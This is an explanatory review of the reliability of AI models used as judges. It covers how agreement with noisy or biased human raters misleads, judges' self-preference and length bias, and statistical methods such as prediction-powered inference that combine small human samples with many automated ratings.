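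In simulations, a random judge began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets on preferences between AI outputs had a lower alpha.

### Agreement with careless raters

Even above that level, mistakes by the human raters limit what agreement can show. Suppose each comparison has a correct answer, people choose it 70% of the time, and the judge's errors are unrelated to theirs. A perfect judge agrees with a person only when the person is right, which is 70% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with a person when both are right or both are wrong:

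0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

If two people each rate 70% of comparisons correctly and make their errors independently, they agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. An automated judge that agrees with people at the same rate is only as accurate as one of these raters, and may be wrong on 30% of comparisons. A judge that agrees with them 66% of the time is clearly more accurate than they are, so noisy ratings can still provide evidence in a judge's favour.

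Noisy ratings make it much harder to tell good judges apart. In this example, the perfect judge and the 90% judge differ by only 4 percentage points in their agreement with people. If each judge rated separate items, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 2,100 comparisons per judge. With people who are right 90% of the time, the gap would be 8 points and about 290 comparisons per judge would be enough.

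The result is worse if the judge and the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in half of the comparisons, and people choose correctly 95% of the time in that half but only 45% of the time in the other. They are still right 70% of the time overall, so a perfect judge agrees with them 70% of the time.

A judge that always picks the longer answer is right only half the time. But it agrees with people on 95% of the first kind of comparison and 55% of the second, an average of 75%, so it looks better than the perfect judge. Two people agree 70.5% of the time instead of 58%, so the biased ratings also look more reliable than the merely careless ones.

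| Judge or rater | Correct | Agreement with people, unrelated errors | Agreement with people, shared preference for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge with errors unrelated to people's | 90% | 66% | 66% |
| Another person | 70% | 58% | 70.5% |
| Judge that always picks the longer answer | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Taking a majority vote of three raters helps only if their errors are unrelated. The majority is then right 78% of the time, so a perfect judge's agreement with it rises to 78%. If the raters share a preference for longer answers, the perfect judge's agreement rises only to 71%, while the judge that always picks the longer answer reaches 78%.

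The alternative annotator test has the same weakness, because it also compares the judge with the other raters' choices. Calderon and colleagues prove that when people choose between options, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets the highest possible average advantage probability. That judge would be right only as often as the majority is. Omar and colleagues state that their version of the test cannot detect errors the judge shares with people, although in their simulation of one such bias, inferior judges still passed less than 5% of the time.

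Automated raters and crowd workers could plausibly make the same errors. The crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study preferred long answers with major factual errors to short correct ones, and developers train many models on human preferences, so those models may learn the same bias. Some crowd workers may also use chatbots to make their choices.

### The cost of dismissing crowd ratings

Some of the evidence for LLM judges comes from crowd ratings. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which proposes a panel of several models, treats Chatbot Arena votes as the ground truth in one of its tests. Zheng and colleagues also used votes from the site. A critic who dismisses crowd ratings therefore can't rely on this evidence to support LLM judges.

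The critic can still cite comparisons with teachers, trained students and professionals, or tests with an answer key. This position is consistent but more expensive, because automated judges pass these checks on some tasks and fail them on others, so each new kind of task needs fresh expert ratings. Experts also make mistakes, and on MT-Bench and GDPval they disagreed with one another roughly 30% of the time.

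How much of the crowd evidence the critic has to give up depends on what is supposed to be wrong with the workers' ratings. If some workers click at random, the ratings would still rank automated judges in the right order, given enough of them. The ranking might be wrong, however, if workers and a judge both prefer longer or more confidently worded answers.

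## Whether conclusions about AI systems change when a model does the rating

An LLM judge can agree with people on most items and still rank the wrong AI system first. Suppose people compare answers from systems A and B 1,000 times and prefer A's in 520 cases. The judge agrees with them in 940 cases and picks B in the other 60, where people preferred A. A then has only 460 wins, so B comes out ahead despite 94% agreement. Conversely, a judge that scores every answer half a point lower than people do gets every score wrong but still ranks the systems correctly.

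Replacing human raters with a model can change the ratings of individual items, the ranking of systems or the absolute level of measured performance. How much each change matters depends on how the ratings will be used. A developer who wants to find and fix bad answers needs accurate ratings of individual items. A customer choosing between two models needs an accurate ranking, and someone deciding whether a model is good enough to give medical advice needs an accurate measure of its absolute performance.

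### The same ranking from different verdicts

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model read the facts of each case, reasoned about whether the state had violated the right and predicted the ruling. The researchers tried a prompt with basic instructions, one with steps written by a legal expert, and one with steps the model had drawn from the Court's official guide.

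Three senior law students rated 60 of the responses, covering 22 cases, and could see the Court's reasoning as they did so. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 rated responses using the same instructions. Comprehensiveness, meaning how fully a response covers each step of the legal test, was scored from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing.

| Prompt | Comprehensiveness, students | Comprehensiveness, judges | Conciseness, students | Conciseness, judges |
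|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 3.95 | 3.61 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 4.13 | 4.38 | 4.49 |
| Official guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 4.10 | 3.92 |

The students and the judges ranked the prompts in the same order on both measures, so a researcher who only wanted to choose a prompt would not have needed the students. This was a fairly easy test, because there were only three prompts and the expert's steps showed the model what the raters would look for.

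The judges' scores for individual responses matched the students' much less well. For comprehensiveness, the correlation between a judge's scores and the students' average ranged from 0.16 for Claude to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. The judges agreed with one another more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a pattern that differs from human judgement, and so can't replace people.

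The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The students gave mostly high scores and were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha can be low despite such agreement when nearly all scores are high. If we take an alpha of 0.09 as the reliability of one student's scores, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the average of three students. The judges also agreed with each other less than the students did on conciseness, with an alpha of 0.08 compared with 0.11.

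The judges and the students also found different weaknesses in the model's reasoning. The legal test asks whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law allowed it, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. The students saw the most serious problems in the model's reasoning about necessity, while the judges gave their lowest scores to its reasoning about the aim with two of the three prompts. A developer who relied on the judges would have picked the right prompt but might have tried to improve the wrong part of the reasoning.

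### Closer agreement on a narrower question

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests how well models handle 30 languages, and its automated scores came much closer to people's. In one task, a model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each score how much of the meaning survived, on a scale from 1 to 5. These judges only have to compare two English texts, and for nearly every sentence they also receive a note on the meaning to look for.

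Three professional linguists scored 300 of these round trips. The three judges' average score had a correlation of 0.78 with the linguists' average score. The correlation between a single judge and a single linguist was about 0.65, so averaging removed some of the noise.

This does not show that the judges were more than twice as good as those in the legal study, because Burkert and colleagues chose equal numbers of round trips from four bands of judge scores. The linguists therefore saw many clear failures as well as good translations. In normal use, most scores are near the top of the scale, so raters would mostly have to tell good translations from slightly better ones, and the correlation would probably be lower.

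On average, the judges scored 0.21 points lower than the linguists. Burkert and colleagues point out that a constant difference doesn't affect the ranking of models, because the same judges score all of them, but the difference varied by language. The judges scored 0.29 points lower than the linguists for languages with the most digital resources, such as German, and on average no lower for those with the fewest, such as Tigrinya.

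The judges therefore understate how much worse models do in poorly resourced languages. The error is about 0.07 on the benchmark's final scale from 0 to 1, much smaller than the gap between German (0.88) and Fijian (0.29). It doesn't change the conclusion that models lose far more meaning in some languages than in others, but it could change the result of a study comparing two languages with similar scores.

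### Consistent judges that score too high

A judge can fail on both verdicts and level while giving almost the same scores every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models that researchers can run on their own computers, each rate 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%.

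Nine people also scored each answer. Llama's scores had a correlation of 0.275 with the people's average and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen's had a correlation of 0.340 and were 9.5 points too high. Llama was therefore less accurate than Qwen, although it was more repeatable. A developer who set a minimum average score for release could have approved a model that people would have failed.

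Disagreement between Tiwari's human raters can't explain these results, because the average correlation between two of them was 0.967, compared with 0.71 for M-GATE's linguists. Perhaps Tiwari's raters shared a detailed standard, or found most answers obviously good or bad.

Both judges are old and small, and a very small version of GPT-2 wrote the answers, so the study is weak evidence of how well today's leading models judge each other. But it shows why running a judge several times is a poor test of its accuracy. The judges' accuracy also depended on the subject. Qwen's ratings correlated with people's at 0.678 on factual questions and 0.132 on writing.

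### A grammar test that became easier

Using a model instead of people to check the questions in a benchmark can raise the scores of the models being tested. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied tests made of paired sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A language model passes an item if it gives a higher probability to the sentence that the benchmark's creators consider acceptable.

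Native speakers don't always agree with the authors. In one English item, only "James is pleasant to flee from" counts as correct, but half the people asked preferred "James is apt to flee from". Researchers therefore ask people to check the items, which costs money and can be difficult in less widely spoken languages.

Tang and Qu had three language models check 348 English pairs that about 20 Mechanical Turk workers had each judged, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French that 12 native speakers had judged. They counted a label as unsupported if no more than half of the people chose the sentence the authors intended.

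When the models chose between the two English sentences, they agreed with the majority of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five workers did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the unsupported labels, while a single worker caught 47%. Because 5.5% of the English labels were unsupported, a program that approved every pair would agree with the majority about 94.5% of the time without catching any unsupported labels.

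The catch rates for English are imprecise because the set had only 19 unsupported labels. The French set had 112, of which the models caught 38% to 46%, compared with 50% for one native speaker.

To see how this would affect a benchmark, Tang and Qu used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the checker. Gemini rated each sentence separately, and they flagged any pair in which it did not rate the intended sentence higher. They then tested ten open language models on all the pairs. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the ten models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the flagged pairs than on the others.

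Removing every flagged pair raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. In French, Gemini flagged 426 pairs, but people supported the labels on 341 of them. It also missed 27 of the 112 labels that people did not support.

The likely explanation is that the checker and the tested models learned from similar text and so misjudge the same sentences. In one French pair, 92% of native speakers preferred a sentence with "copinages" to one with "plugs". Most of the automated checks flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred "copinages". Deleting the pair removes a question that people answer better than most of the models.

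Tang and Qu did not test this explanation directly, but they ruled out a simpler one, that any item someone objects to might just be hard. The models did 13.7 points worse on pairs that a single person had flagged, but they did even worse on the pairs flagged by each of the automated checks in the main study.

The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, with at most two of the 45 pairs swapping places. But scores were higher on the filtered benchmark, so a reader of it would think the models know more grammar than they do.

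Human checking raises scores too, because models do badly on items with unsupported labels, so a fair comparison is between the two filtered versions. Scores in French were 3.4 points higher after Gemini's checks than after people's, but in English there was no difference on average. A replication in Dutch also found almost no difference. The harm may depend on how many items the checker removes, since Gemini flagged about a quarter of the French pairs and less than a tenth of the English and Dutch ones. The tested models were small, with at most nine billion parameters, so leading models might gain less.

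### Order and length

A judge's errors change a ranking when they favour one system over another. In an early study of LLM judges, Zheng and colleagues reported that the order and length of answers influenced the verdicts. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of LLM judges, later research found that changing the order of the answers could change the ranking of the systems.

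Shuffling the answers keeps their order from helping either system, but a judge that favors the first answer still shrinks the better system's lead, as raters who click at random do. If a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 30% of comparisons and prefers system A in 60% of the rest, A wins only 57% overall.

Shuffling does not remove a preference for length, but the size of that preference varies between judges. In Tiwari's study, the correlation between length and score was 0.16 for people, 0.09 for Llama and −0.11 for Qwen. Adjusting for length barely changed how well the judges agreed with people. The answers averaged only 130 characters, which left little room for padding, so a judge that ignored length there might still reward it in a five-page report.

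### Preference for their own output

LLM judges also tend to favour text that they or related models wrote, which researchers call self-preference. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tested whether six recent models could do its employees' work. None of the models met the standard for employees on any task, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

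Epoch graded the work by hand. If it had let the models grade themselves against its employees, it could have concluded that the models were ready for jobs in which staff would have rejected or revised their work.

In an earlier round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart that crammed in too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. This suggests that a model might overrate its own work because it overlooks flaws such as clutter both when making a chart and when rating one.

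Researchers can measure self-preference by having several judges rate the same answers, so that differences in the answers' quality can't explain gaps between judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked the same answers to medical questions. Judges placed the two answers from their own family (models from the same developer) 1.27 places higher on average than judges from other families did. Two models with similar average ranks could easily change places if the researcher switched to a judge from another developer.

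The researchers also had judges rank answers without the five criteria from the main test, in case the criteria favoured a certain style. The judges still ranked their own answers 1.26 places higher, compared with 1.22 when they used the criteria.

Stricter criteria don't solve the problem either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges yes-or-no questions that a computer program could also answer, such as whether a text had followed an instruction. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed output if it was their own. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 20% of other models' failures would pass more than 30% of its own.

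On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Pombal and colleagues note that such a difference could decide the ranking of leading models. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

A model is right to prefer its own answer when that answer is the best one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate this legitimate preference from harmful preference. When stronger models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. But when their answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. Having models reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this harmful preference.

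Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the self-preference measured in AI judges comes from the judges' own mistakes rather than from favouring themselves. If a judge mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia, it will choose its own answer over one that says Canberra, but it would also choose another model's answer that says Sydney. The researchers estimate that accounting for such mistakes could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

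A model used as a judge may favour its own text, or text from any model that makes the same mistakes. The difference matters for fixing the judge but less for reading a ranking, because in both cases models that share the judge's mistakes get higher scores than they deserve. Removing the names of the models that wrote the text solves neither problem.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced a few words in each answer with synonyms, and model judges favoured their own answers less. The preference came back when the researchers removed more of the differences in style. Judges may therefore respond to the content of an answer as well as its wording.

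Self-preference is sometimes too small to matter. In M-GATE, judges gave models from their own company only 0.025 points more on the five-point scale than the other judges did, and nearly all of that difference came from the Google judge. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found little or none when four models revised text to meet instructions that could be checked. Judges may be less biased when the questions are narrow, although Pombal and colleagues found plenty of bias with criteria that were just as easy to check.

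A requester can't count on a newer model to be fairer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and found that more capable ones often showed no less self-preference.

A judge from another company can still be biased. Developers often train models on text written by other models, and *Preference Leakage* found that judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. If company A trains a model on text from company B's model, B's judge may favour A's model over an equally good rival. The requester may not know of the connection, because the two models have different names and owners.

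Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *UDA* that judges with different preferences produce different rankings. A researcher who uses one judge will not see this disagreement, however many answers the judge rates. Comparing several judges can reveal it, but can't show which ranking people would have given.

### When people legitimately disagree

The comparisons so far use the average or majority human judgement as the target. That is harder to defend when raters are judging whether a joke is offensive or a chatbot's advice about drugs is safe, because careful raters can disagree about such things.

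Suppose each of system A's answers offends 40% of people and each of system B's offends 10%. Most people find each answer acceptable, so a judge that always gives the majority verdict approves them all. Its ratings match the majority's on every item, but they give both systems the same score and record no offense from either.

The majority verdict can also hide a group that mostly disagrees with it. If a group makes up a fifth of users, and an answer offends 70% of that group and 10% of everyone else, it offends only 22% of users overall and the majority label is "acceptable". A developer who wants to know whom a product will upset needs to know how views differ between groups.

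Aroyo and colleagues created the DICES dataset in 2023 to preserve this information. It contains many people's safety ratings for each chatbot conversation, along with details such as the raters' age and ethnicity. Researchers can use it to see whether raters disagree about an answer and whether their ratings differ by group.

How well models match human raters varies a great deal, even apart from these differences. Bavaresco and colleagues compared the two on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 language tasks. According to Tiwari, agreement varied substantially by model, task and the quality being judged. Omar and colleagues' later results also depended heavily on the task. Felkner and colleagues, cited by Tang and Qu, concluded that models could not replace people in building fairness tests.

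The grammar study measures more directly how using models as raters can hide disagreement. On 50 of the English pairs, fewer than three-quarters of the workers supported the official label. A single worker's choice went against that label 34% of the time on these pairs, compared with only 5% to 14% for the three language models. A researcher who asked the models would therefore have seen far less disagreement with the labels than one who asked a few people.

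Asking a model the same question many times doesn't necessarily fix this. Its answers may vary, but that random variation isn't the same as disagreement between people with different experiences. If the model calls an answer offensive in 22 of 100 runs, the requester still doesn't know which people would object, or whether roughly 22% of them would.

A requester could instead tell the model to answer as a member of a particular group. Tang and Qu's French prompt told the models to answer as native speakers of Quebec French when choosing between sentences, but they still missed more than half of the labels that native speakers had rejected. Judging grammar differs from judging offence, but the result is a reason to check imitated opinions against those of real members of the group, which means the requester has to recruit some of them.

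Defenders of LLM judges can reply that a small, underpaid crowd may not represent the range of views either. If a requester picks three raters at random from the population in the earlier example, there is a 51% chance that none belongs to the group that mostly objects. Real crowds are not random samples, and adding raters from the same platform won't bring in people who don't use it. Low pay might make this worse by putting some people off, although Andersen and Lau found almost no sign that pay changed who took part in their study.

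Carelessness also does more harm here than to a ranking. If 30% of raters choose between "offensive" and "acceptable" at random, an answer that offends nobody will appear to offend 15% of people, and the answer that offends 22% will appear to offend about 30%. Collecting more votes won't correct either figure.

To check attention without discouraging minority views, requesters can repeat some items instead of paying a bonus for agreement.

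The reply is a good argument against relying on three anonymous raters, but it doesn't make a model's answer representative. A requester who knows who the raters are can see which groups are missing and recruit them, as Prolific did for its paid panel. The panel's rankings differed by age group, so no single judge's ranking could have matched them all.

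## Combining a few good human ratings with many automated ones

A requester can have an LLM judge rate every item and people rate a small random sample, then use the human ratings to estimate how far off the judge is. Because the sample is small, the requester can afford to pay those people well, give them more time or hire specialists.

This differs from the usual way of checking a judge. In the alternative annotator test, for example, researchers use human ratings only to decide whether the judge is good enough to replace human raters. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that researchers then discard those ratings and that any errors the judge still makes enter the results uncorrected.

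### How the correction works

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method, which survey statisticians had long used for averages. The estimate is

judge's average on many items + (people's average − judge's average, on the items both rated)

If the automated judge scores 7 points higher on average than the human raters on the items both rated, the requester subtracts 7 points from the judge's average on the rest. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

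The sampled items must be typical of the whole set, so the requester can't send human raters only the interesting ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the judge must also be independent of the sample. If a requester rewrites the judge's prompt until its ratings match the human ones, the gap between the two will be smaller on those items than elsewhere.

### A worked example

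Suppose people compare models A and B on 200 items and prefer A on 54% of them. An automated judge prefers A on 61% of the same items and on 62% of another 10,000. The corrected estimate is 62% + (54% − 61%) = 55%.

The combined estimate's precision depends on how often the automated judge and the people agree. Suppose they agree on 140 of the 200 items (70%) and disagree on the other 60. If people chose A 108 times and the judge chose it 122 times, then both chose A on 85 items, the judge alone on 37, and people alone on 23.

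A choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0. The variance of the human ratings is 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248. The gap between the person's rating and the judge's is 1 or −1 on 30% of items and 0 on the rest, with an average of −0.07, so its variance is 0.30 − 0.07² = 0.295. Because the gap varies more than the human ratings do, the simple correction is less precise than using the human ratings alone. With the 200 human ratings the requester paid for, it is only as precise as about 166 human ratings without the judge.

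Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight, λ (lambda), that depends on how useful it is:

people's average + λ × (judge's average on many items − judge's average on the items both rated)

The estimate equals the simple correction when λ is 1 and uses only the human ratings when λ is 0. The best λ is the covariance between the human and judge ratings, divided by the product of the variance of the judge's ratings and 1 + n/N, where n is the number of human ratings and N is the number of items that only the judge rated. The covariance is the share of items on which both chose A, minus the share expected by chance: 0.425 − 0.54 × 0.61 = 0.096. This makes the best λ about 0.39 and the estimate 54% + 0.39 × 1% = 54.4%.

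The correlation, ρ (rho), shows how much the judge helps:

ρ = 0.0956 / √(0.54 × 0.46 × 0.61 × 0.39) = 0.393

With unlimited judge ratings, the tuned correction multiplies the effective number of human ratings by 1/(1 − ρ²). Here ρ² is 0.155, so the 200 human ratings give an estimate as precise as about 237 would alone. With 10,000 judge ratings, the equivalent is about 236.

If the judge and the people instead agree on 85% of items, both choose A on 100 items. The covariance rises to 0.171, ρ to 0.702 and ρ² to 0.493. The 200 human ratings are then equivalent to about 394, or 387 with 10,000 judge ratings.

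| Method | Estimate and 95% margin, 70% agreement | Estimate and 95% margin, 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% ± 1.0 | 62% ± 1.0 |
| 200 human ratings alone | 54% ± 6.9 | 54% ± 6.9 |
| Simple correction | 55% ± 7.6 | 55% ± 5.4 |
| Tuned correction | 54.4% ± 6.4 | 54.7% ± 5.0 |

The judge's margin of error is tiny because it accounts for chance but not for the judge's own bias. A requester who relied on the judge would be sure that people prefer A. After correction, the result is too close to call, even with 85% agreement.

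Corrections have worked about this well on real data. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, describes a test on R-Judge, a benchmark on the safety of AI agents. The automated judge was about 13 points off. The corrected 90% intervals were still valid and were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from human labels alone. Narrowing the intervals that much using only human labels would have required about 42% to 56% more of them.

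### Why the saving is limited

Adding judge ratings soon stops helping. Kim calculates that matching the precision of n human ratings always takes at least n(1 − ρ²) human ratings, however many items the judge rates. If ρ² is 0.7, matching 200 human ratings takes 65 when the judge rates 2,000 items, and at least 60 however many it rates. But a ρ² of 0.7 is demanding, since in the worked example the judge and the people would have to agree on about 92% of items. At 70% agreement, matching 200 human ratings would still take at least 169.

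Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it rates, correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The theorem applies to yes-or-no scores when the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model earns a positive score. Then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the multiplier cannot exceed 2.

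Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 90 of those answers correctly, so each makes ten mistakes. If the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also fails ten right ones, only half of the failures it reports are real. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used alone. If the judge misses five wrong answers and fails five right ones, ρ² drops to 0.20 and each label is worth about 1.25. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time but would add no information.

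The worked example doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because people prefer model A on only 54% of items and the judge agrees with them more often than that. The multiplier happens to be below 2 at 85% agreement, where it is 1.97, but it would be about 3.3 at 92% agreement.

Dorner and colleagues also tested the limit on existing benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the multiplier came close to 2 for some models but never reached 2. The theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it rates, so the limit still applies when both are replaced with newer models.

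A requester can do better if judging is much easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the multiplier rises from 2 to 4. A judge can also report how likely an answer is to be right instead of just yes or no. When Llama 3.1 405B did this on MMLU, the multiplier rose slightly above 2 for a model only 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for a stronger model.

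### Choosing which items people rate

The theorem assumes that people rate a purely random sample. Later researchers have tried to get more from the same number of ratings by using the judge's scores to help choose which items people rate.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted items into ten bands by the judge's score and had people rate about the same share of each band. They then averaged the human ratings, weighting each band by its size. The judge's scores affected which items people rated but were not included in the average.

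They tested this on three collections of human preferences, using existing ratings for a quarter of the items. Without the bands, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher. With the bands, even the best possible version of the usual correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 3.5%, because it mostly used the same information.

The bands helped most in a test of 19 question-answering systems, where raters checked whether a cited source supported each answer. Without them, the error was more than twice as high for many systems. This result probably doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, since checking a source is often easier than finding one.

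Sending people more of the items that the judge rates with low confidence is riskier. Across the 19 systems, the effect on error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in its top band as almost certain to have good sources, so the rule cut the human ratings there from 25 to five. People accepted only 77% of those answers, which shows that the rule can leave few human ratings where the judge is confident but wrong.

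A better estimate for each system did not always lead to a better choice of system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction based on one model's answers may not fit another's. If a judge overrates its own developer's models by 5 points and underrates a rival's by 2, a shared correction leaves the 7-point difference in place. To be safe, a requester has to buy human ratings for every model, so 20 models with 200 ratings each would require 4,000 ratings.

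### Better pay or more ratings

Doubling the pay halves the number of ratings a budget can buy, so each rating has to be twice as informative to break even. If 40% of raters click at random, the average rating is 0.6², or 0.36, times as informative as a careful one. Doubling the pay then breaks even if it cuts the share of random clickers to about 15%. If 30% click at random, the share has to fall to 1%. If fewer than about 29% do, even perfect attention from every rater would not make up for the lost ratings.

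This is a high bar, given how modest the gains were in most pay experiments. Better ratings are easier to justify when cheap ones are biased in one direction. Suppose $1,000 buys either 200 careful ratings at $5 or 5,000 cheap ones at 20 cents, and the cheap ones are biased towards model A by 3 points. The cheap ones are slightly better, with a typical error of about 3.1 points against 3.5 for the careful ones. With $10,000, the typical error falls to 1.1 points for the careful ratings but only to 3.0 for the cheap ones.

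*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found a similar pattern when training models with accurate labels priced at $1 each and weak labels at 10 cents each. Weak labels alone were best for budgets up to $64, a mixture for budgets of several hundred dollars, and accurate labels alone above $1,024.

Whatever the pay, a requester should usually spread the ratings over as many items as possible. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that the best way to find the better of two classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) is to buy one noisy label for each of many items, instead of taking the majority of several labels per item. However, a requester who buys only one rating per item can't measure how often raters agree.

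When a cheap judge is also available, the requester has to decide what share of items to send to people. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share for the simple correction:

√[(judge's price / human price) × D / (V − D)]

D is the average squared gap between the human and judge ratings, and V is the variance of the human ratings. In the worked example with 85% agreement, D is 0.15 and V is 0.248. If a human rating costs $1 and a judge rating costs one cent, people should rate about 12% of the items. If a human rating costs $4, that share falls to about 6%. With 70% agreement, D is larger than V, so the rule is to ignore the judge and have people rate everything.

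The tuned correction still adds some precision at 70% agreement, but perhaps not enough to justify its cost. At one cent each, 10,000 judge ratings cost $100 and add as much precision as about 36 human ratings, which would cost $36 at $1 each. But an expert assessment cost $86 in GDPval, and at that price 36 ratings would cost about $3,100, so even a weak judge could be worth using.

### Errors in the human ratings

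The correction assumes the human ratings are accurate, so any systematic errors in them carry over to the corrected estimate. Suppose raters prefer model A on 54% of items, partly because its answers are longer, but would prefer it on only 48% if they checked the facts. An automated judge that ignores length picks A on 48% of items, both in the human-rated sample and in the remaining items. The simple correction adds the 6-point gap between the human and automated ratings to the judge's correct 48%, so A wrongly comes out ahead with 54%.

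Random clicking pulls the average human rating towards 50%, so the correction adjusts the automated ratings towards the wrong figure. It also weakens the correlation between the human ratings and the automated judge's, which makes a good judge look less useful than it is.

When a small human sample is used to correct many automated ratings, its quality matters more than in a large crowd study. A requester can spend the money on raters who know the subject and have time to check facts. Crowd workers can also replace the automated judge, with experts rating a sample to correct them. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies there too.

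The correction also fixes only the average. It doesn't show which of the judge's other 10,000 verdicts are wrong, so it is little help to a developer looking for bad answers. And it doesn't show how groups of people differ unless each group has enough raters. If the 200 ratings came equally from five groups, each group's result would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

### Showing people the judge's answer

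Some requesters have people review a model's suggestions. These people are then no longer an independent check on the model, though reviewing may be quicker than starting from nothing.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers on Prolific. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted.

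GPT-4's suggested labels did not save workers time. Workers without them averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for those who saw them. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed attention checks about as often as the others.

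Workers' labels moved much closer to GPT-4's when they saw its suggestions. Without suggestions, a majority of workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, and the shift occurred even when workers were told that the suggestions came from AI. The number of excerpts labelled with the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data rose from four to 19, which could change what a health department concludes about why people get vaccinated.

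GPT-4 also appeared to be much better at the task when its labels were compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones, was 0.79 against their labels and 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons.

Some of the shift could be an improvement, because a suggestion may remind people of a theme they overlooked. The study had no expert labels to check this against. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so experts might resist suggestions more. Schroeder and colleagues did not vary pay, but they suggest testing whether workers with different incentives would accept suggestions more quickly.

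Ratings collected this way would undermine the statistical correction. In the worked example with 70% agreement, suppose people see the judge's choice first and adopt it on half of the items where they would have disagreed. They now choose A on 57.5% of items, the gap shrinks from 7 points to 3.5, and the corrected estimate rises from 55% to 58.5%. Agreement rises to 85%, so the margin narrows from 7.6 points to 5.4 and the result looks more reliable. This can also happen without the requester's knowledge if raters consult a chatbot. A requester who uses human ratings to correct a judge should therefore hide the judge's verdicts until people have given their own.
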